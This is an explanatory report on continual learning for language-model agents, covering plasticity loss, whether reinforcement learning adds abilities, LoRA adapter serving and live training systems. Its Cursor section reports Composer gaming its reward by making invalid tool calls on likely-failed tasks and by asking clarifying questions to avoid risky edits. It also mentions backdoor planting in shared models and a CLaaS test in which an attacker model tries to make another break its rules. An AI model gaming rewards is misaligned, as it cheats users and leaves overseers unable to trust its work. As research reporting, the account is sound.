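A network can also become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, it can leave old abilities intact. It also differs from a lack of capacity, because the network may have enough weights, but training no longer adjusts them effectively.

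Researchers have proposed several causes, which *SingularClip* (2026) summarises. Some units in the network stop responding to almost any input, and training then hardly changes their weights. Updates left over from earlier tasks can conflict with the current one. The weights also tend to grow during training. In networks that rescale their internal signals, making all the weights larger doesn't change the output, so an update of a given size has less effect. The effective learning rate is

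α_eff = α/‖θ‖,

where α is the nominal learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate halves.

Most of the evidence on plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn, comes from small networks and artificial tasks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested for it in GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it.

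Training on more languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model. The effect was fairly small, and differences between languages often hid it. Models trained on all eight languages mixed together also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes of task can't be the only cause.

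The researchers fitted a formula for the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so larger models last longer but not in proportion to their size. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This is close to a result in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), where billion-parameter models did worse after fine-tuning if they had trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion tokens, and the formula predicts none before about 9 trillion.

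The two experiments may have measured different things, although their agreement is encouraging. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* describes models that become so fragile that almost any change to their weights does damage. A fragile model can perform badly after fine-tuning because it forgets more, even if it learns the new task as easily as before.

Extended further, the formula puts the start of the decline at about 10 trillion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model and 60 trillion for a 70-billion-parameter one. By this estimate, Llama 3 8B would already be past that point, and Llama 3 70B would be well short of it. But the estimate for 70 billion parameters extrapolates to more than 200 times the size of the largest model tested. A model past the start of the decline also still learns, but less efficiently.

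Post-training would add little to these totals. One RLVR pass through the company's 650 usable tickets generates about 200 million tokens, so adding a trillion would take about 5,000 passes. Tokens may be the wrong measure, though, because narrow reinforcement learning could do more damage per token to a network's ability to learn than varied text does, and these experiments didn't include any such training.

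If loss of plasticity does become a problem, engineers can partly remedy it by resetting inactive units, adding noise to the weights or penalising large weights during training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause to target. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one part of the eighth layer had become nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, even though the number of inactive units did not keep rising.

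### Adding memory or adapters over time

The company could avoid running out of capacity by adding weights as the agent learns. Merging each LoRA adapter into the main weights wouldn't help, because each new lesson would still have to fit in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. A memory layer with a fixed number of entries doesn't add capacity as the agent learns either, because it is part of the model's size from the start. Adding entries later or keeping every adapter separately makes the model larger, so it counts as scaling.

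Adding memory entries enlarges the model in the way that appears to matter most for storing facts, even if each token uses only a few of the new entries and answering takes hardly any more computation. Li's results suggest that rarely used weights still store facts. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, total size accounted for 67% of the variation in factual knowledge, compared with 41% for the number of weights in use.

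The amount of growth can still be very small. Storing all 170 million bits of the company's six-month record would take only 85 million parameters at 2 bits each, about 0.12% of a 70-billion-parameter model, assuming that added weights store facts as efficiently as the original ones. But if the company kept a separate adapter every week and each was 1% of the main model's size, the system would be 52% larger after a year, which would amount to scaling. A fair comparison would report the added parameters alongside the gain, and most people would probably accept growth of a fraction of a percent a year.

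There is less evidence that growing a model protects its old abilities. Süalp and Rezaei (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth*, compared two 7-billion-parameter models, one of which had been built by copying and stacking the layers of a shallow network until it was four times as deep. After three new tasks, reading comprehension scores had fallen from 36.7% to 33.7% in the stacked model and from 37.1% to 31.4% in the ordinary one. But the stacking took place early in pretraining, and both models stayed the same size while they learned the new tasks, so the result is modest evidence about how to build a model and little evidence about adding parts to one in use.

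Separate adapters also divide what the agent has learned. A ticket about the billing service's configuration files might need one adapter for billing and another for the language, and the control program would have to identify and load both. Adapters that work well alone may interfere when combined, because nobody trained them together. Merging them into shared weights lets training adjust the lessons to work together, but it brings back the risk of forgetting that the company had hoped to avoid with separate adapters.

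## Whether post-training adds abilities the base model lacks

A model with spare capacity may still have no way to learn new skills. RLVR rewards attempts that the model makes itself, so it can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. If RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable, the company's agent will improve for a while and then stop, and the company will have to wait for a better base model.

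### Pass@k

To tell a new ability from a more reliable one, researchers give the model many tries at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13. Suppose RLVR raises its success rate from 2% to 80%. This looks like a new ability when the model gets one try (k = 1), but with 100 tries (k = 100) the score only rises from 87% to nearly 100%.

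No number of failures proves that an ability is missing. A language model gives almost every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited tries it would eventually write any proof or program. "The base model can't do this" therefore has to mean that it can't do it within some practical number of tries.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did. In another run, accuracy on the training problems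 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern also held in coding, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

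Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k if it makes the model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@100 is almost 100%. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 90% and reduces the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@100 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR only draws on reasoning the base model already has. They also found that training on a much stronger model's written solutions does add abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. The dispute is therefore limited to training on rewards.

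### Where training widens the range

The same comparison sometimes favors the trained model even when both models get many tries. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested it with up to 1,024 tries. On most tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. They describe this as consistent with ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. ProRL reported that models came to solve a wider range of problems, mainly where they had started out weak.

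The training data mattered too. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming test.

These experiments can't show what was in the base model's pretraining data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled that data by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic steps. They then ran reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

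Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems of up to 10 steps. It raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42% when the model practiced on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could sometimes solve. Much easier or much harder practice problems led to little or no gain in pass@128. This could explain much of the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and coding, which pretraining already covers heavily.

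The other experiments by Zhang and colleagues are more relevant to the configuration language. They set the same arithmetic in a new subject and varied how much of the pretraining data covered that subject, using only its simplest problems. When the subject made up none of the data, or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1%, the transfer worked even on problems of 20 steps.

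The same study also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that trains the model to predict text from a narrower set of data. With equal total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. But mid-training used up to a billion tokens, for a model pretrained on ten billion. That is enough to count as further pretraining, which the stricter reading of "without scaling" rules out.

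When reinforcement learning starts may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), researchers applied it directly to unfinished base models, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school mathematics. A base model's pass@k also roughly predicted how well it would do after training, so a company could measure pass@k before paying for a training run.

### Combining skills the model already has

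Post-training can add a new ability by teaching a model to combine skills it already has. In a 2025 experiment by Yuan and others, models first learned functions such as f and g separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)), which their earlier training had not included. The new skill also carried over to other settings.

Other attempts have mostly failed without some help. *OMEGA* (2025) found that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills but in almost all cases couldn't solve problems that needed two of them together. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems if the model had first seen worked examples with two. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though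 the model could solve each problem separately.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and how well it carries out the individual parts when someone else combines them.

- If the model has the parts and sometimes produces full solutions, rewards can make those solutions more common.
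- If it has the parts but almost never combines them, it probably needs a few worked combinations first.
- If it lacks some of the parts, it needs to learn them in another way before rewards can help.

In Qu's tests on three small models, some versions could reliably do each part of a task but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. This is the same problem as with unanimous groups. A modest number of worked examples that combined the parts was enough to start large gains.

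*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help on real mathematics. In each of three rounds, the researchers found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 tries, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points for ordinary RLVR. The gain is hard to interpret because some of it may come from the teacher. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model that had already learned to reason at length had a pass@1 of 0% on AIME 2024, so training may partly have restored abilities that the test conditions suppressed.

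The company's teacher could be an engineer. If the agent can write each kind of configuration block but never a whole valid file, twenty of her files might be enough to get RLVR started.

### Agents that use tools

Reinforcement learning could add more abilities when a model works with tools, because the model has to decide what to do next from what it has just found. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. For the hardest type of question, such as the nationality of a film's director, the second search depends on the result of the first. Out of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 at least once in 64 tries, and the version trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, solved 81. A version trained on expert examples for the same training problems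 solved 73.

Zhai and colleagues see this as a real expansion of the model's abilities, but the trained model gained only five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. On mathematics problems without the tool, it gained three and lost three. The comparison between GRPO and imitation training is stronger evidence, since the GRPO-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model did not, and missed only one that the imitation-trained model solved.

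*KARL* (2026), which trained a larger search agent, reports a clearer gain. The trained agent's best result in two tries beat the original agent's best in sixteen. *KARL* presents this as a sign of new abilities, but raising every success rate eightfold would produce much the same result, and sixteen tries are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### When reliability becomes a new ability

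Even a clear rise in pass@k doesn't prove the model has learned a new way to solve a problem. If training raises a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1000 goes from about 10% to nearly 100%, though the model could already find the solution before training. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability among existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves in a given number of tries.

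They also compared strategies directly, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers. On one coding question, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. The original model could probably already use some of these strategies but rarely did. A strategy it used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

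The distinction between adding an ability and making an existing one more reliable matters less when training proceeds in stages. Suppose a task has three steps and the base model gets each one right once in 1,000 tries. It would complete the whole task about once in a billion tries, more than any company could afford to run. If the model can practise each step separately, with its results checked, until it succeeds 90% of the time, it will complete the whole task about 73% of the time. Training has only made existing behaviour more common at each step, but in practice the model has a new ability.

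The self-play experiments with Lean proofs came close to this, using easier theorems as stepping stones to ones that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend practising on tasks that the model fails in one attempt but solves when given more, and choosing new ones as it improves. The 2026 work has therefore moved the dispute from whether reward training can add abilities to when it can. The best-supported answer is that it can add them in steps, if pretraining or worked examples have taught the component skills and the model always has a next task within reach.

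### How gains grow with compute

More practice also costs more, and the returns shrink. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the score R after training with compute C to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, if R₀ is 20%, A is 80% and B is 1, the model reaches 50% at C_mid and about 75% with ten times as much compute. Multiplying compute by ten again adds only five more points.

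The fitted ceiling depends on both the training recipe and the model. The study behind this curve used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). In that study, a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the performance of an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and then surpassed it, so keeping the model small limits performance even when post-training works.

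It is hard to predict from early training whether performance will level off. Cheng and colleagues fitted two functions to the first 200 steps of two runs: a straight line in the logarithm of compute and a curve with a ceiling. Both fitted almost equally well. When the runs continued to step 350, the mathematics run followed the straight line, while the run with added coding problems levelled off.

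### Ord's argument and the replies

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning scales so badly that it could not drive progress for much longer. He started from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute.

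He then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute, which other estimates suggest helps about as much as 1,000 times more thinking. By his rule, matching such a step would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers' earlier gains from reinforcement learning had added little compute because they started from almost nothing. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute barely changes total training compute, but once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times larger.

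Ord also thinks most of the gain comes from longer reasoning. In one comparison, training helped somewhat at a fixed answer length, but it helped much more by letting the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Training is a one-time cost for the developer, but users pay for those extra tokens every time.

Ord's numbers are rough, since the o1 chart had no figures on its compute axis and AIME is a single competition. They also describe the effect of adding chips to a given method, and Ord accepts that better methods could do more. One critic agreed with him about reinforcement learning but disputed his belief that pretraining had stalled. The critic argued that GPT-4.5 disappointed people because it used only about 10 times as much compute as GPT-4, while a full step would be 100 times, and that the chips for a full step would arrive between 2028 and 2030. The critic expected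 the expansion of RLVR from 2025 to 2027 to be a one-time gain on top of pretraining, which would remain the main source of progress. Ord replied that the mathematical scaling laws may well hold, but that each tenfold increase in pretraining had brought smaller practical benefits than before.

So both sides expected that reinforcement learning alone would not sustain general progress. The company, however, needs a much smaller improvement than a new model generation would bring. Its training runs would be small, so further gains would still be relatively cheap. Longer reasoning would be a poor substitute for fluency in the configuration language, because a fluent agent should need fewer tokens to write a file.

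### OpenAI's base models were still improving

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and published in November 2026, gives unusually direct evidence about pretraining. It reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, held out from training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

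The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after the upgrade to the 0.76 model. He describes post-training as bringing out abilities that pretraining already created.

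The same data also contain evidence for post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. This fits with Epoch AI's finding, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

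The flat stretch may be partly misleading, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, an unchanged loss per token would mean about 9% less loss per character. Ord suspects the chart's shape is a measurement artifact; thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Two base models can also predict code equally well but differ in size or in what else they know.

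### What a clean test would hold fixed

New model releases don't show how much pretraining and post-training each contribute, because developers usually change both. The two stages also interact, since a better base model gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on. The scores below are invented to illustrate the problem.

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 40 | 50 |
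| New base model | 55 | 80 |

Suppose a model scores 40 on a benchmark and its successor, with a new base model and new post-training, scores 80. The public sees only these two scores. The new post-training would add 10 points to the old base model, bringing it to 50, but it adds 25 to the new one, so there is no single correct way to divide the 40-point improvement between pre-training and post-training. To learn what post-training could do for a model already in use, someone has to apply the new post-training to the old base model and measure the score.

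A clean test would hold the parameter count and pretraining fixed and compare the same model before and after post-training, with no added mid-training. Both versions would get the same tools and the same number of tokens per answer, so that longer reasoning wasn't mistaken for better reasoning. The original model would also get worked examples in its prompt, because on PostTrainBench such examples alone recovered much of the gain from training. Any use of a stronger model's solutions would need a separate comparison. Researchers would then measure pass@k on unseen tasks, from one try to about a thousand, and report the compute used in post-training. They could also compare the results with spending the same compute on more pretraining.

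If the base model failed a task 1,024 times in a row and the trained model usually solved it, that would be good evidence of a new ability. The failures would only show, with 95% confidence, that the base model's success rate was below about 0.3%. To test continual learning, researchers would also have to repeat the training from the updated weights and check whether the model kept learning to solve more tasks.

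The company could run a small version of this itself by setting aside 100 old tickets and letting the untrained agent try each one 256 times. This would cost about $5,000 at 20,000 tokens per attempt. Tickets the agent solves only once or twice would show where more practice on similar work might help. An engineer would have to check the tickets it never solves to see whether the agent lacks a skill or only fails to combine the skills it has.

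## Serving updated weights to many users

A model that has learned one company's habits is of little use to anyone else, so it has to run for that company alone, which can cost far more than training it.

### Why shared weights are cheap

To generate one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and multiply them by the numbers for that token. Reading takes much longer than multiplying, so a server handles many users' requests in a batch, reading each weight once and using it for all of them. This works only if all the users are served by the same weights.

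The weights of Llama 3 70B occupy 140 GB. Four Nvidia H100 chips, each reading 3.35 terabytes a second, can read them in about 10 milliseconds. A single user would get around 96 tokens a second and, at $3 an hour per chip, pay about $35 per million tokens. But in those 10 milliseconds the chips have enough computing power to process about 300 tokens, so 100 users could share them at nearly the same speed for about 35 cents per million. The real saving is smaller, because the chips also have to read each user's context separately.

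Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches, because each token uses only some of the weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous sequences to run efficiently. He also estimates that one person running a private copy might use the chips at least 100 times less efficiently. A large firm whose staff and agents generate thousands of sequences at once could afford its own full copy, but the company with one coding agent could not.

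### How LoRA separates the updates

With LoRA, which Edward Hu and others introduced in 2021, customers can share a layer's main weights W and still have their own updates, because training changes only A and B in

W′ = W + BA.

If the layer has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has 8,192 × 8,192 weights, or about 67 million. At rank 16, A has 16 rows of 8,192 numbers and B has 8,192 rows of 16. Together they have 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 trained weights, 1/256 as many as W. B usually starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

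The product BA would be as large as W, but the server never has to multiply it out. For an input x from customer c, it computes

Wx + B_c(A_c x).

A_c reduces the 8,192 inputs to 16 numbers, and B_c turns those into a small correction to each output. Most of the computation is in Wx, which uses the same weights for everyone, so one batch can include requests from hundreds of companies. Merging an adapter into the main weights prevents this sharing, because the merged weights are specific to one customer.

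A rank-16 adapter for all the large matrices in Llama 3 70B's 80 layers has about 207 million weights, or 0.3% of the model, and takes up roughly 400 MB. Storing a separate adapter for each of a thousand customers would take about 400 GB, compared with 140 TB for a thousand full copies of the model.

The small size limits what an adapter can learn, since each correction can depend on only 16 combinations of the layer's inputs. According to Transformer, LoRA is suitable for small updates but not for large changes of skill. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on. When the vendor replaces that model, the company has to train a new adapter, so it should keep the tickets and lessons it used the first time. The old model, with its adapter, could also act as a teacher for the new one.

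### Learning from everyone or from one company

The alternative to separate updates is to train one shared model on everybody's use.

| | One shared model | Adapter per company | Full copy per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to learn from | All customers' work | One company's work | One company's work |
| Cost of serving | Lowest | Slightly higher | High, unless the company can fill its own batches |
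| Privacy | Other customers' answers might reveal private code | Lessons stay with the company | Lessons stay with the company |
| A bad lesson | Can affect everybody | Affects one company | Affects one company |

A model shared by many users gets far more data than a model updated for one company. Cursor Tab, a code-completion model, handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours. A company that makes one in 10,000 of those requests would need more than two years to make 33 million. The volume matters because weight updates still have poor sample efficiency, but most of the shared data contains nothing about the company's billing service.

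If one engineer gives a wrong correction, data from thousands of other users may outweigh it in a shared model, while a separate adapter has little other data to counteract it. But a deliberate attack is more dangerous in a shared model, where Patel worries that users could plant backdoors. He also expects vendors to push customers towards shared learning, by subsidising those who allow training on their sessions or denying the best models to those who refuse.

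A vendor could combine the two, with a shared model that learns general skills and an adapter for each company's own knowledge. However, every update to the shared weights would change the model that the adapters were trained on. Small changes might do no harm, but after enough of them the vendor would probably have to retrain every adapter.

### Cursor trains on live use

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has the best-documented shared system. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the Tab model's reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

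0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor didn't need a separate program to filter out bad suggestions, like the one GitHub Copilot had in 2022.

The method requires on-policy data, so Cursor releases each new version to users and trains on their reactions to it. In September 2025, each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly the same number of suggestions as before, assuming they did the same amount of work. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but isn't a new programming skill.

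Conventional releases can also improve completions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new Copilot model, and 20% more characters that users accepted and kept. The Tab figures alone therefore don't show that live training works better than a conventional release.

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. The system collects billions of tokens of use, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of benchmarks and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Some users got the updated Composer 1.5 and others didn't, which allowed a direct comparison:

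| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, but they come from real work rather than a benchmark. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles produced them or whether later cycles continued to add to them. They report that the reward is noisy and needs large batches even when the data is on-policy, which is discouraging for a company with a single agent.

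Composer also learned to get rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers corrected the reward in both cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when their work isn't done. But Cursor caught the clarifying questions through its own monitoring, so the process still depended on people watching it.

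For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor used a form of self-distillation. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, the training software inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model towards the predictions it made with the reminder. One such mistake among hundreds of tool calls would barely affect a final reward. Cursor did this in a training run before release, not on live use. It also pretrained the base model further on code, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so post-training doesn't account for all of Composer's progress.

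None of this would teach Composer one company's configuration language. Jackson and colleagues say only that they are exploring versions for particular organisations. They expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge finished work instead of a single edit.

### CLaaS: learning behind a chat interface

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a prototype in which an agent's own use trains its adapter. The agent sends its requests to what looks like an ordinary chat service, and connecting it takes one changed line of code. Behind the interface, two jobs run at the same time:

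1. One H100 answers requests and stores each response with its score in a buffer of up to 512 examples.
2. Once the buffer holds at least 32 examples, a second H100 draws random batches from it and trains a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

The server loads each new version of the adapter while it continues to answer requests.

The agent meets each situation only once, so it can't be trained with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Fallah and colleagues instead tried PPO and REINFORCE++, which can learn from a single scored attempt, and SDPO, a self-distillation method that also uses written feedback.

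To get more out of scarce experience, CLaaS uses each example for many updates. This is a different purpose from that of replay against forgetting. As the model changes, its old responses become less representative of what it would do now. PPO corrects for this by multiplying a token's effect by

ρ = (probability under the current model) / (probability when the model wrote it),

and limiting how much a large change in probability can affect the update.

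In the test, Qwen3-8B had to obey several rules in its instructions while another model tried up to three times to make it break one. The attacker learned from each failed attempt, and a program checked whether Qwen3-8B obeyed the rules. There were 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the researchers saved the model after each group. The table gives the percentage of attacks Qwen3-8B resisted, averaged over nine runs. The loss is the drop, in percentage points, from the model's best score on earlier groups.

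| Method | Later groups, before training on them | Loss on earlier groups | All groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Past feedback in context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The 61.2% is the most encouraging figure because the model had not yet trained on those scenarios. Reusing data raised SDPO's final score from 45.3% when each example stayed in the buffer for one update to 75.2% when it stayed for up to 50. REINFORCE++ improved as the limit rose to 25 updates but collapsed at 50.

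The company could collect this much data, and the hardware is cheap. Each training step took 5 to 10 seconds and each scenario 30 to 60 seconds, so training could keep up with use. But the test suited the method well, because after every failure the model received feedback that the user's message was an attack and that the model's instructions took priority. That lesson applied to all 100 scenarios, while the company's tickets have no single lesson in common. The model that kept feedback in context had only 20,000 tokens for it, so a longer context might have narrowed the gap. Fallah and colleagues also measured forgetting only within this task, so the effect on the model's other abilities is unknown.

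The researchers chose the settings by hand, and a learning rate that was too high ruined the model within one or two groups. A service with thousands of adapters would need software to find safe settings for each one. The experiment trained only one adapter, so it didn't test how well the system would serve many customers at once.

Some companies already sell this kind of training. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, an 18-person start-up whose platform collects data on how an open-weight model performs at a company and uses it to retrain the model automatically. Its customers include Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and Rogo, which serves financial firms. Trajectory's founders say that people stay in control of the training. The article doesn't report how much the models improve, so it is better evidence that companies want this training than that the training works.

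### What the leading labs had shipped by December 2026

The leading labs' best-known learning features change what a model reads, not its weights. One example is the memory feature in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that agents can learn from every session, but the feature stores what they learn as files, which developers can edit and export.

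In May 2026, Anthropic added a feature called "dreaming" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganises the memory files. Developers can let it make changes automatically or approve them first. Despite the name, this isn't the practice in simulated workplaces that Patel imagines. OpenAI's ChatGPT also has a memory feature, which supplies saved details and past conversations as context.

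Files are commercially better for customers because they can be moved to another vendor's model, while an adapter for a closed model works only with that model. Patel compares leaving a vendor whose model has learned on the job to firing an employee with months of experience, and expects vendors to charge more once customers are locked in.

Labs let customers change weights in some cases. For example, Google's Vertex AI service offers LoRA tuning of Gemini models, according to Transformer. Each customer gets a separate update but has to prepare the data and start the training, so this is closer to ordinary post-training than to learning on the job.

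Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes Google research on a "sleep" method, which Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni presented in October 2026. The model holds new information in short-term memory while in use. During scheduled offline periods, it activates small groups of previously unused weights, distils the new information into them, and then trains on examples it generates. When it learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly dropped. The architecture stays fixed, so the method avoids scaling the model, at least until the unused weights run out. Google had not announced the method as part of a product.

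No leading lab was publicly known to have shipped a general-purpose model whose weights update automatically from each customer's work. The closest was Composer, which belonged to the AI company SpaceXAI by July 2026, according to News Anyway's *AI Lab Product Releases Accelerate* (2026). Composer's live training updates the weights automatically, but for all users together and only for coding.

### How the 2025 forecasts have held up

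Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month left in the year, no agent on public sale learns a job the way the engineer does. The prediction might seem closer to correct to someone who thinks good notes and a long context are enough, and the labs may have systems they haven't released.

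His employer, Dario Amodei, gave no date. In a July 2025 interview (The Singju Post, 2025), he said that models would transform the economy even without continual learning. He compared them to ten million Nobel-level biologists who can't read new textbooks but would still make many discoveries. He also saw no technical barrier to a context of 100 million words, about as many as a person hears in a lifetime, though the largest windows in early 2026 held only one or two million tokens. He expected methods that update the weights to succeed through scale and "a slightly different way of thinking". Self-distillation results since then offer some support for this, but SDPO's trouble with four tasks in a row suggests that problems remain.

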